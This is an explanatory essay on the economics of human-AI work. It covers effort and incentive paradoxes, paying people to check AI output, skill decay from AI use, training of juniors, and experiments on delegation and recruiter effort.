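The number *E* combines how good the AI's work is when it succeeds with how often it succeeds. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, treat the two separately. In their model, output depends on the worker's effort and skill and on help from the AI. The AI helps on a share *q* of tasks and contributes nothing on the rest, and the worker chooses how much effort to make before finding out whether the AI will help.

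Suppose an officer has to write a credit report. A complete report is worth 1 and a half-finished one 0.5. The officer weighs this value against the effort of writing, which is 0.2 for a whole report. Without AI, the officer writes all of it. Now add an AI that works 90% of the time and, when it does, writes half the report. The officer writes only the other half, because writing the AI's half as well would help in just 10% of cases, for an average gain of 0.05 and extra effort of 0.1. Average output falls from 1 to 0.95. If the AI improves so that it can write the entire report, still 90% of the time, the officer writes nothing and average output falls to 0.90.

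Raising the AI's success rate can also lower output. If the AI that can write the whole report works only 75% of the time, it fails often enough that the officer writes everything and output stays at 1. When its success rate rises to 90%, the officer leaves the report to the AI and output drops to 0.90. The officer is better off, because 0.90 with no effort is more than 1 minus 0.2 for effort. The firm is worse off if it wants finished reports and doesn't bear the officer's effort. The example still gives the firm little reason to buy the 75% version, which is harmless only because the officer doesn't use it.

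Aouad and colleagues prove that better AI can raise or lower output, depending on how quickly the value of extra work falls. If output follows a quadratic curve that flattens towards a maximum, the worker cuts effort by exactly the average amount of help the AI gives. The total work done then stays the same on average but varies more from task to task. Because returns diminish, the bad cases reduce output by more than the good ones raise it, so average output falls. If the curve is logarithmic, the worker cuts effort by less than the AI's average help, and a more capable AI always raises output. A firm would need to know which curve describes its work before concluding that it should weaken its AI.

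### Limiting what people see or believe

A firm could also keep a strong AI but show people less of what it finds. Lu and Tomlin (2025) study this for managers who forecast demand. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises their result: a prediction machine may reduce the managers' forecasting effort, so the firm has to weigh the value of disclosing information against the effect on their incentives.

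In the loan example, hiding the AI's answers at random doesn't help. An officer who sees half the answers of an AI with *E* = 0.8 is in the same position as one working with an AI with *E* = 0.4, and the firm earns 0.72 instead of 0.848. The firm could gain from hiding information only by choosing carefully what to hold back.

Qi and Wang's own model gives a reason to look first at what workers believe about the AI. In the model, a worker divides limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always increases their joint output, because the worker uses the time saved for more projects. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range a larger AI then lowers output. The firm can respond to this by correcting the belief and keeping the AI. But correcting workers who underrate the AI can reduce profit,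 because the firm pays for the AI on every project and may benefit when workers take on fewer projects and do each one more carefully.

### What does it cost to pay for attention?

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, argue that paying people to check an AI becomes harder as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, people have to spend effort reviewing output that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

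Suppose the AI is right with probability *r*, and an officer can catch every error by making an effort that costs *c*. The firm sees only whether the final answer is right, and pays a bonus *W* if it is. An officer who checks gets *W* − *c*. One who signs without looking gets *rW* on average. Checking is worthwhile for the officer only if

*W* ≥ *c*/(1 − *r*).

The bonus must be at least 10*c* when the AI is right 90% of the time and 100*c* at 99%. The work is no harder at 99%, so the extra 90*c* is a pure gain to the officer, which economists call a rent.

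Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, workers can choose any level of effort, with diminishing returns. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *r*). The simple formula therefore describes the growth in pay correctly, though the exact multiple depends on the task.

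The formula holds only if the officer's pay can't fall below zero. The incentive to check depends only on the gap between the pay for a right answer and the pay for a wrong one. Without that limit, a firm whose AI is 99% reliable could pay the officer *c* for a right answer and fine them 99*c* for a wrong one. Careful checking would then cost the firm just *c*, though few employees would accept those terms.

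It also assumes that the firm pays case by case. If the firm pays a bonus only when all the answers in a batch of 100 are right, an officer who checks nothing has a 37% chance of receiving it when the AI is 99% reliable. The bonus needed is about 158*c* for the batch, or 1.6*c* per case, compared with 100*c* under case-by-case pay. At 99.9% reliability, it is 10.5*c* per case, compared with 1,000*c*. Yin and colleagues prove that no rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem entirely, and for a batch of a given size the required pay still grows without limit as errors disappear. But a firm that can make its batches larger as the AI improves can greatly slow this growth.

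### Paying for the errors people catch

A bonus for correct results is expensive because it mostly rewards the officer for answers the AI got right. A firm that records the AI's answers could pay only for corrections. With an AI that is 99% reliable, the bonus for each correction would have to be 100*c*, but the firm would pay it once in a hundred cases, an average of *c* per case. But officers would wait a long time between bonuses, and a lender may not learn for years whether a correction was right.

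Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The firm makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of 20*c* is enough, and the average cost is again *c* per case, however reliable the AI is otherwise. The AI is deliberately unreliable, but the firm knows which errors it planted and can correct them before they do harm.

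The scheme works only if people can't tell planted errors from real ones. When a decision has just two options, an officer could also collect every bonus by reversing all the AI's answers without reading a file. To prevent this, the firm would have to reward officers for leaving correct answers alone as well, which roughly doubles the cost to 2*c*. Yin and colleagues leave out this strategy because they assume that a worker who makes no effort submits the AI's answer. In their tests, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. No real workers took part, so these savings depend on people responding as the model assumes.

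The firm also pays less for checking if people know where the AI tends to fail. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time and all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of cases. Within that group it is wrong one time in five, so a bonus of 5*c* is enough. The firm pays it on one case in twenty, an average of 0.25*c* per case overall. In this example, the firm gains more from an AI with known weaknesses than from a lower error rate.

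### Pay or the decision right?

The officer in the contracting paradox doesn't care what the answer is, so the right to decide would not be an incentive and the firm can only use pay. The officer in Athey and colleagues' model does care which loan goes ahead, so the comparison can have the opposite result.

The firm could keep the AI in charge at *E* = 0.8 and pay the officer a bonus for each answer the officer finds, even when the AI has also found one. In the running example, the best bonus is only 0.01, and it raises the firm's payoff by about 0.0001. A larger bonus would cost more than it brings in, because four-fifths of the officer's answers duplicate the AI's and the firm would also pay for effort the officer makes anyway. The firm earns 0.848 under human authority without a bonus, compared with 0.829 under AI authority with one.

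Suppose the officer cares little which loan goes ahead, so that *b* is 0.1 instead of 0.8. Without bonuses, the firm still does slightly better under human authority, earning 0.806 against 0.804 under AI authority. With the best bonus for each arrangement, it earns 0.810 under AI authority and still about 0.806 under human authority. So a bonus can replace the right to decide when people have little personal stake in the choice. When they care a lot and their preferred option costs the firm little, letting them decide is a cheaper way to motivate them.

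### When the firm stops paying for careful work

A bonus scheme has to make careful work more attractive than good-enough work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) studies what happens when AI makes good-enough work much easier and careful work only a little easier.

In their model, careful work always succeeds, while passable work succeeds with probability *q*. If the two cost the worker *c*(H) and *c*(L), the firm has to pay at least

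(*c*(H) − *c*(L))/(1 − *q*)

for a success to make careful work worthwhile. This has the same form as the contracting paradox, but the AI now acts on the top of the fraction. By making passable work easier it widens the gap in effort, and the required pay goes up even though both kinds of work have become less tiring.

For example, suppose a success is worth 8 to the firm. Careful work costs the worker 3, while passable work costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The firm pays 4 for a success and keeps 4, and the worker gains 1 after effort. An AI then lowers the cost of careful work to 2.5 and of passable work to 0.2. The firm would now have to pay 4.6 for careful work, keeping only 3.4. It therefore switches to passable work, where it need only cover the worker's effort of 0.2 and earns 3.8 on average. The firm's profit falls from 4 to 3.8 and the worker's gain falls from 1 to 0, even though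 careful work with the AI would have produced more total value for them than before.

The firm might prefer that the AI did not exist, but it may be unable to prevent its adoption. Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt the AI on their own will do so even when this leaves both them and the firm worse off. In their extension of the model to a labour market, firms post fewer vacancies when good jobs become less profitable. Workers then have worse alternatives and accept low-effort jobs more readily, which encourages other firms to switch to low-effort jobs too.

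If firms keep paying for careful work, better AI can raise some employees' pay. In Colliard and Zhao (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, AI raises the chance that an investment succeeds even when the worker slacks off, so the firm must pay a larger rent to keep the worker careful. Colliard and Zhao also find that AI can increase the demand for finance workers. Both models contain the same incentive problem, so whether AI raises or lowers wages depends partly on whether the firm still thinks careful work is worth paying for.

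### When should the firm drop the human check?

Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm 2,000 times as much as the effort of checking one case. The firm can then compare the average loss from leaving the AI alone with the bonus that would make an officer check.

| AI's reliability | Average loss per case with no check | Bonus per case for correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200*c* | 10*c* |
| 95% | 100*c* | 20*c* |
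| 98% | 40*c* | 50*c* |
| 99% | 20*c* | 100*c* |
| 99.5% | 10*c* | 200*c* |
| 99.9% | 2*c* | 1,000*c* |

With this kind of bonus, the firm should drop the check once the AI is more than about 97.8% reliable. In general, if an uncaught error costs *L*, the firm pays for checking only when *L* is at least *c*/(1 − *r*)², even though checking is worth the effort whenever *L* is above *c*/(1 − *r*). At 99% reliability, those thresholds are 10,000*c* and 100*c*, so the firm drops a worthwhile check whenever an error would cost an amount between the two.

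The table also shows why a firm might turn down a better AI. The firm's cheaper option costs 10*c* per case with a 90% reliable AI and 40*c* with a 98% reliable one, and it falls below 10*c* again only above 99.5%. If officers could do the whole job without AI for 15*c*, the firm would use a 90% AI but prefer manual work to any AI between about 93.3% and 99.25%. The firm's choices match the three responses to the paradox in the Wharton summary: limiting adoption, relying on the AI and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI.

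A cheaper way to pay for checking removes most of this problem. If planted errors keep the cost at 2*c*, the firm should keep its officers checking until the AI is 99.9% reliable, and it has no reason to prefer a worse AI before then. The firm therefore has a reason to weaken the AI or drop the check early only if it has no better way to pay than a bonus for each correct result.

The officer may also stop checking sooner than the firm wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In the paper's main numerical illustration, a person working alone succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI succeeds 55% of the time, a worker who is poor at spotting its mistakes and only moderately fast does the task by hand, and the institution's payoff is 6.75.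 If the AI improves to 65%, the same worker hands the task over and checks so lightly that about 95% of the AI's errors go unnoticed, and the institution's payoff falls to 5.2.

At 75%, the worker doesn't check at all, but the AI is now as good as the worker and the institution's payoff rises to 7.5. The payoff would be 8.5 if the worker checked as hard as possible, though the worker has no reason to. So a slightly better AI lowers the institution's payoff, while a much better one raises it.

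In a model where the firm pays for output, Siderius and co-authors (2026) also find that profit can both rise and fall as AI quality improves. According to Aouad and colleagues, that work adds the longer-term problem that the firm's most profitable choice may erode its workers' skill.

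## How does the answer change when skill takes time to build and can be lost?

In the models so far, the loan officer's ability is fixed, and the officer chooses only how much effort to make. If ability fades without practice, the firm may have a second reason to keep work from the AI, even when officers always do their best. Several recent papers model how a firm would respond.

### Giving up future skill for output now

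Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to an AI and who knows that the worker's skill will fade as a result. Let *u* be the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the worker's skill, measured as what the worker produces unaided. Output is then

(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*.

The first term is the work the person still does alone, and the second is what the AI adds. Caosun and Aral reuse three letters from the authority model with different meanings. α is the part of the AI's contribution that doesn't depend on who uses it, and β is how much more it contributes when the user is skilled. γ reduces the gain from each further step of AI use, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β. Client strategy has a low α and a high β, because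 the AI adds little unless a veteran consultant knows what to ask it.

Skill changes over time according to

d*S*/d*t* = κ*S̄*(1 − *u*) − κ*S*,

where *S̄* is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Practice pulls skill up towards *S̄*, and AI use displaces practice. If *u* stays constant, skill settles at *S̄*(1 − *u*), so someone who hands half the work to the AI ends up with half their potential skill.

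The decision-maker maximises total future output, discounted at a rate δ. In the simplest case β is 1, so the AI adds the same amount whatever the worker's skill. AI use then pays only if

α > κ*S̄*/(δ + κ),

and the best intensity is the gap between the two sides divided by 2γ. The right-hand side is the cost of the lost skill. It is less than *S̄* because the loss builds up gradually and later losses count for less.

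With γ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1, *S̄* = 1 and α = 1, the threshold is 0.75 and the best *u* is 0.125. Output jumps from 1.00 to about 1.11 on adoption, then declines as skill falls towards 0.875. Output drops below 1.00 after about seven years and eventually settles at about 0.98, so the worker ends up less productive with the AI than without it.

A far-sighted firm would still choose this, because the gains come first and the losses are small and come later. The discounted total is 10.16 with the AI and 10.00 without it. With these values, the long-run loss occurs whenever α is between 0.75 and 1.25, and it is largest at α = 1. The loss can be larger if γ is smaller. With γ = 0.15, the firm raises *u* to 0.83, skill falls to 0.17 and output settles at about 0.90.

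In this model, concern for skill leads a patient firm to restrict its use of AI a great deal, but not enough to keep skill intact. A firm that ignored the future would set *u* at 0.5, four times the patient firm's level, and its output would start at 1.25 and fall to 0.75.

### When a manager with a short horizon decides

The analysis so far has also assumed that the decision-maker bears all the consequences of the lost skill. A manager who expects to leave the job in about three years has a discount rate of about 0.33 and sets *u* at 0.26 in the same example.

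| Years after adoption | Output, patient decision-maker (*u* = 0.125) | Output, three-year manager (*u* = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Long run | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Output falls below its old level after about four and a half years, by which time the manager has probably left. Over a career discounted at 0.1, the worker's total is 9.97. It would have been 10.00 if the firm had never adopted the AI and 10.16 if the worker had chosen how much to use it. Caosun and Aral call this outcome the augmentation trap. In the example, it occurs when the manager's discount rate exceeds 0.30.

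The worker's loss is tiny partly because the model counts everything the worker produces as the worker's own gain. An employee on a fixed salary would get none of the early boost and still lose 26% of their skill. Workers may also value skill for reasons that don't appear in the firm's output. Caosun and Aral give the example of a software engineer in a city with many employers, where coding ability makes it easier to change jobs. An engineer in a company town has less reason to resist a workflow that erodes that ability.

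If β is below 1, the AI helps weak workers more than strong ones, so weak workers use it more and lose more practice. Caosun and Aral argue that this can split a workforce permanently, with some people reaching full skill and others losing all of it. The split doesn't occur with the values in the numerical illustration from the April 2026 version of their paper, which sets full skill at 5, α at 2.5, β at 0.3, γ at 1, and κ and δ at 0.1. With these values, a worker with no skill would produce a discounted total of 15 by leaving everything to the AI and 25 by practising without it, so a far-sighted decision-maker would choose practice. The split does occur if α is 5. An unskilled worker would then produce 40 by leaving everything to the AI, more than the 25 from practising, while a fully skilled worker would still produce more without the AI (50) than by leaving everything to it (47.5).

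### Skill as a reserve for when the AI fails

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI always works, so skill matters only for everyday output. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) considers an AI that sometimes fails and leaves the worker to do the task alone. The firm chooses *engagement*, meaning how much of the work passes through the person, and can raise it through deeper review, more hands-on work or more cases referred upwards. Raising engagement differs from giving a person the decision right, but both keep work with a person that the AI could do.

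The model has two periods and focuses on workers who are less capable than the AI when it functions correctly. Engaging these workers lowers output today because it brings the result closer to their own level. It also lets them learn, whereas workers the firm leaves idle lose skill. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from an AI that functions correctly about half the time, since they need both a functioning system to learn from and failures to practise on.

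A firm whose workers cannot leave lets the AI do as much as it can in the second and last period, because there is no later period to prepare for. In the first period, the firm engages workers only to prepare them for the AI's failures in the second. It engages each worker just enough to reach a target level of skill for the second period, if that is possible.

In the paper's illustration, the AI correctly completes half of a standard workload when it works. It fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. The target is about 0.25, or a quarter of the workload. The firm fully engages workers whose current skill is below about 0.22, partly engages those between 0.22 and 0.29, and lets everyone else's skill decline. It invests most in the weakest workers because they have the most to learn and because raising their skill adds least to their wages.

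In this version, a more *capable* AI in the second period doesn't change engagement, since the worker's skill matters only when the AI is off, but a more *reliable* AI reduces engagement. If the expected failure rate in the second period is 30% instead of 35%, the firm engages nobody. If it is above about 39%, the firm fully engages every worker below the AI's level. The choice is this sensitive because wages in the illustration rise almost in proportion to skill, so a small change in the value of a fallback shifts the target a lot.

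Skill is also harder to maintain when the AI is more reliable. To keep the same level of skill, a worker in this example needs 57% engagement if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. The firm therefore becomes less willing to pay for practice as workers need more of it.

### Who pays for skill that workers can take elsewhere?

An officer who can tell a sound restaurant from a failing one is useful to any lender. In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the economist Gary Becker argued that firms will not pay for training in such general skills. Once trained, a worker can get a job elsewhere at a wage that reflects the full value of the skill. The first employer must match that wage or lose the worker, so it recovers nothing from the training. As Singh and colleagues quote Becker, the cost "would be borne by trainees, not by firms",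 usually through lower pay during training. Firms and workers share the cost only of skills that are useful at one firm, such as knowing a bank's own systems.

On this reasoning, a firm whose officers can easily leave has less reason to restrict AI to preserve their skill. Singh and colleagues find the same when workers take little account of how much a job will teach them. In that case, each of two competing firms engages its workers no more than a single firm whose workers cannot leave would, and usually less.

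The result can change if workers care about what they will learn. Singh and colleagues assume that salary bands and market benchmarks fix pay, so a firm can't outbid its rivals but can attract people by offering work that builds their skill. The offer appeals most to workers just below the AI's level because, in the paper's model, wages rise faster at higher levels of skill. The firm also loses least by engaging these workers, since they are already nearly as good as the AI. Workers' ability to change employers can therefore shift the firm's investment from its least skilled workers to its most skilled.

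Singh and colleagues prove this reversal for the last period of their model, where neither firm needs a fallback for later and attracting workers is the only motive. In the first period, firms have both motives and the outcome is less clear. In one of their examples, firms ignore a worker in the first period and fully engage the same worker in the second, because only in the second does the firm that offers the practice benefit from being attractive to workers.

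With mobile workers, a more capable AI also increases engagement, because workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In one illustration, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, so making an already reliable AI more reliable reduces engagement.

Two identical firms can end up behaving in opposite ways. In another example, one firm fully engages its workers, while the other doesn't engage its workers at all and hires from the pool that the first has trained. The second firm earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47). The example needs an AI that fails 72% of the time at first and workers who learn very quickly, so it shows only that free-riding is possible, not that it is likely. But if all firms want to be the second one, together they will train too few people.

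### How juniors paid for their training

Firms have trained many people in portable skills, often by having them do useful work while they learned. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary and pays for the training. The associate accepts lower pay in return for learning the profession. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in exchange for training.

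*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. AI increases how much a junior has to know before being useful, but it may also make fully trained people more productive. In the model, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI if a fully trained graduate produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

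A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a graduate produces 1 unit of output a year and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. The junior earns nothing during training but can leave at any time and live on what they can already produce. The firm has to teach slowly enough to get years of work in return, but fast enough for the junior to stay. If training lasts *T* years, the junior can start at no more than *e*^(−0.1*T*) of a graduate's output, and the firm's gain in today's terms is *T* × *e*^(−0.1*T*). This gain peaks at 3.68 when training lasts ten years and the junior starts at 1/*e*, or 37%, of a graduate's output.

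An AI that matches only a junior at 30% changes nothing, because the firm would have taught the junior more than that at the outset anyway. If the AI matches a junior at 50%, the ratio is 2. The firm has to bring recruits up to 50% before they are useful and has less left to sell them, so training shrinks to 6.9 years and the gain to 3.47. At 80%, training lasts 2.2 years and the gain is 1.79. But if the AI matches a junior at 50% and also raises a graduate's output to 1.5, the ratio is 3 and the gain rises to 5.5. (These figures credit a junior who outperforms the AI with everything they produce.)

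So a ratio below *e* doesn't end apprenticeship by itself. At a ratio of 2, the firm keeps 94% of its former gain. Training ends when the gain no longer covers the cost of hiring and teaching, which happens sooner at firms where teaching is expensive. These firms are predicted to stop hiring juniors, even if trained people remain valuable. A junior who could borrow against future earnings would pay for the training instead, but lenders can't repossess a skill if a loan isn't repaid. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) lists possible remedies, including government grants or loans and contracts that keep graduates on lower pay for longer. Each puts a substantial cost on either the apprentice or the public.

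### Who learns from whom?

Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, AI can affect who teaches the people in them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies *tacit* knowledge, practical skill that people can't fully write down and that others learn by working alongside them. In the model, each novice works for one expert and later becomes as skilled as that expert. The best experts pass on their skill to several novices at once, which drives economic growth.

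Suppose the best officer at a bank has a skill of 1.0 and trains four recruits to the same level. AI takes over some of the routine work, so the officer needs only two recruits, and the other two go to an officer whose skill is 0.7. All four still have jobs, and total output rises at first because the second officer can now run a team. But the four recruits end up with an average skill of 0.85 instead of 1.0, and they will later train others.

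The market doesn't correct this, because novices would pay to work with the best experts but have no savings, and their wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore ignore part of the future income that a training place creates. Ide finds that such automation can reduce total welfare across generations, even though every firm that adopts it gains. The effect reverses if AI saves experts enough supervision time for them to take on more work and more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits the case where novices are displaced, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where those novices go.

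*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. The firm first cuts juniors, whose tasks are the easiest to automate. As AI learns more of the seniors' work, it becomes cheaper to have juniors do that work with AI, and the junior share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035 in the main scenario. But juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks the AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these each year. A firm that wants its own seniors has to set such tasks aside for juniors. It has little immediate reason to do so, because the loss of output is zero until 2032 and 1.5% by 2035, though it reaches 9% by 2050. Catrinescu assumes the pace of adoption instead of estimating it, so the dates are less reliable than the order of events.

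### Knowledge that everyone shares

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. A doctor who investigates a case learns about the patient and also adds a little to the profession's general knowledge. The doctor benefits only from the first, but the second also helps people the doctor will never work with.

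The AI in the main model gives advice about the particular case. It improves each decision and so reduces the effort people make. Less effort means less new general knowledge, which evolves according to

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*) + Σ².

*X* is how precisely the community understands the general facts, *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much the community learns from their effort, and Σ² is how fast the world changes, making old knowledge obsolete.

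General knowledge also makes effort more worthwhile, so a decline in knowledge can reduce effort and cause further decline. Whether this continues depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues give effort a cost of *e*^*a*/*a*, where a lower *a* means a stronger response, and find a critical value of 1.25. If general knowledge is already scarce and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. When *a* is 1.2, actual effort falls to 18%, which isn't enough, and knowledge eventually falls to zero. When *a* is 1.5, effort falls only to half, and knowledge recovers.

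When effort responds this strongly, more accurate AI widens the range of starting points that lead to collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy every starting point does. Each person is still acting sensibly, because the advice improves their own decisions. So the model gives no reason to expect anyone to restrict AI voluntarily, though a very large firm that pools what its staff learn might capture enough of the benefit to do so. According to the MIT Stone Center, the analysis supports a temporary moratorium on such AI, to rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

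This is a drastic remedy to base on a model with strong assumptions. In the main version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues cite its role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates such knowledge, the collapse stops above zero. The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge, which fits a doctor better than a driver following a navigation system. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and treats everyone within a generation as identical. In such a model, older people who keep learning and teaching for their own reasons cannot slow the decline.

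### When is a skill not worth keeping?

Practice takes time from other work, so a firm shouldn't preserve a skill merely because people have it. In Caosun and Aral's model, full automation leaves the worker with no skill but raises long-run output if α − γ is greater than *S̄*. Their examples are data entry and routine correspondence. With γ = 0.15 and the other values as before, an AI with α = 1.2 does all the work and produces 1.05, more than the 1.00 of a fully skilled person. With α = 1.1, the firm still automates everything, but output eventually settles at 0.95.

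The case for keeping a fallback also weakens as failures become rare. In Singh and colleagues' illustration, once the AI's expected failure rate is below about 10%, an engaged worker's extra skill is worth less than the output the firm gives up for it, even if the firm never has to pay higher wages for that skill. The result is similar in the authority model. When the AI finds the right loan 95% of the time and has the authority to decide, the officer's own findings add only 0.002 to the firm's payoff, so the firm would lose almost nothing if the officer lost all their skill.

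These figures are based on the assumption that all failures are equally serious. If a skilled person were worth 20 times as much during a failure as in ordinary work, the 10% threshold would fall to 0.5%. Firms therefore have a much stronger reason to preserve skills for rare, high-stakes emergencies than for routine tasks that can wait until the AI is working again.

Workers may also gain new skills while losing old ones. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves this out, and that a programmer who forgets the details of a language may get better at designing systems or evaluating the AI's code. If the new skills are useful and lasting, the worker could be better off even where the model predicts a loss. The effect on the firm depends on whether the new skills help when the AI fails, and skill at directing an AI may be of little use during an outage.

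A firm can sometimes reverse a decision to let a skill go. With κ at 0.3, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years and 78% in five. This assumes that the worker only needs to resume practice. A firm that has stopped training juniors may have nobody who can resume it, and if other firms have also stopped, it can't hire replacements either.

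## Do people make less effort when the AI is better or holds the decision?

The authority model predicts that people make less effort when they lose the right to decide, and also when the other party becomes better informed. Experiments with AI have mostly tested the second prediction, because they leave the final decision with the person. The clearest test of the first prediction is a laboratory game without AI.

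### When one person loses a decision to another

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. A principal and an agent both see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is the principal's favourite, one is the agent's, and the rest pay nothing. Each player earns 40 points from their own favourite and either 20 or 35 from the other player's.

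The principal first decides whether to keep the right to choose a card or give that right to the agent. Each player then chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of finding out what every card pays. An effort of 5 costs about 0.06 points and an effort of 100 costs 25. The player without the decision right recommends a card, and the other player chooses one.

About 290 students in Zurich played one of four versions for ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round. Measured relative to the safe card's 10 points, α and β were each either 0.33 or 0.83. Most agents had to choose an effort level for both arrangements before they knew who would decide, so the table mostly compares the same people with and without the decision right.

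| α | β | Agent's effort without the decision (predicted) | Agent's effort with the decision (predicted) | Choices of zero effort without the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 22.8 (25) | 68.1 (45) | 39% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 14.3 (25) | 68.3 (55) | 49% |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 26.5 (35) | 58.7 (45) | 29% |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 17.3 (35) | 65.1 (55) | 50% |

In every version, agents made far more effort when they held the decision right. The gap averaged 45 points, more than double the 20 that the model predicts. Part of this excess is due to what agents expected of the principal. Given those expectations, the most profitable efforts would have been about 31 points apart. Nearly all of the remaining 14 points came from agents with the decision right, who worked harder than was most profitable for them.

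In the model, β doesn't affect the effort of an agent who lacks the decision right, but in the game such agents made 8 or 9 points less effort when β was low. Employees who strongly dislike the AI's choices might therefore make less effort once the AI decides, even if their findings would still matter when it fails.

Agents without the decision right also responded only weakly to how well informed they thought the principal would be. By the model's formula, they should have raised their effort by 6 points for every 10-point drop in the effort they expected from the principal, but they raised it by only 1.6. This evidence is weaker because Fehr and colleagues measured these expectations rather than varying them at random. But if people respond to AI in the same way, their effort will depend more on who decides than on how reliable the AI is.

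The game probably exaggerates the gap, because principals who gave up the decision cut their own effort from between 48 and 66 to between 16 and 21, which gave agents more reason to search. An AI would work just as well after losing the decision right. If the principal's effort stayed at its original level, the model's predicted gap would shrink from 20 points to about 12.5.

Even a large gap in effort would only slightly raise the reliability at which a firm should let the AI decide. The ratio of agents' effort with the decision to their effort without it was roughly twice what the model predicts. In the earlier loan example with α = 0.9, doubling that ratio raises this break-even reliability only from *E* = 0.875 to 0.89, because the AI should always decide once *E* reaches α.

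Fehr and colleagues also found that principals kept the decision too often. In the two versions where α was 0.83, principals would have earned more by delegating, but they delegated only 36% and 43% of the time. Those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more than those who did not. Most principals who kept the decision expected agents to work hard enough to make delegating worthwhile, so mistaken expectations do not explain their choice.

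Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. In another version of the game, principals who delegated could not search for information, so the agent had nothing to overrule. They delegated 67% of the time, compared with 41% in a similar version where they could search, although delegating paid less. The game therefore supports the claim that people work harder when they hold the decision, but it casts doubt on whether principals will delegate to get that effort.

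### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on AI and effort varied how good the AI was. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to review 44 job applications each. They decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

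Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions gave its accuracy. Everyone reviewed the first four applications unaided and the next eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, and learned after each decision whether it was right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

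| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

(The figures for the AI groups add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average of the group without AI.)

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent over 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a statistically clear difference and the "falling asleep" of the paper's title. But the 85% group spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference arose because the weaker AI slowed people down, whereas the authority model predicts that any AI should reduce effort. Recruiters may have spent some of the extra time working out whether to trust the weaker AI's recommendation. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of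 times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ clearly between any of the groups.

The recruiters also put in little effort to begin with, so it could not have fallen much. At 20 seconds each, 44 applications take about 15 minutes, and the recruiters had been hired for an hour.

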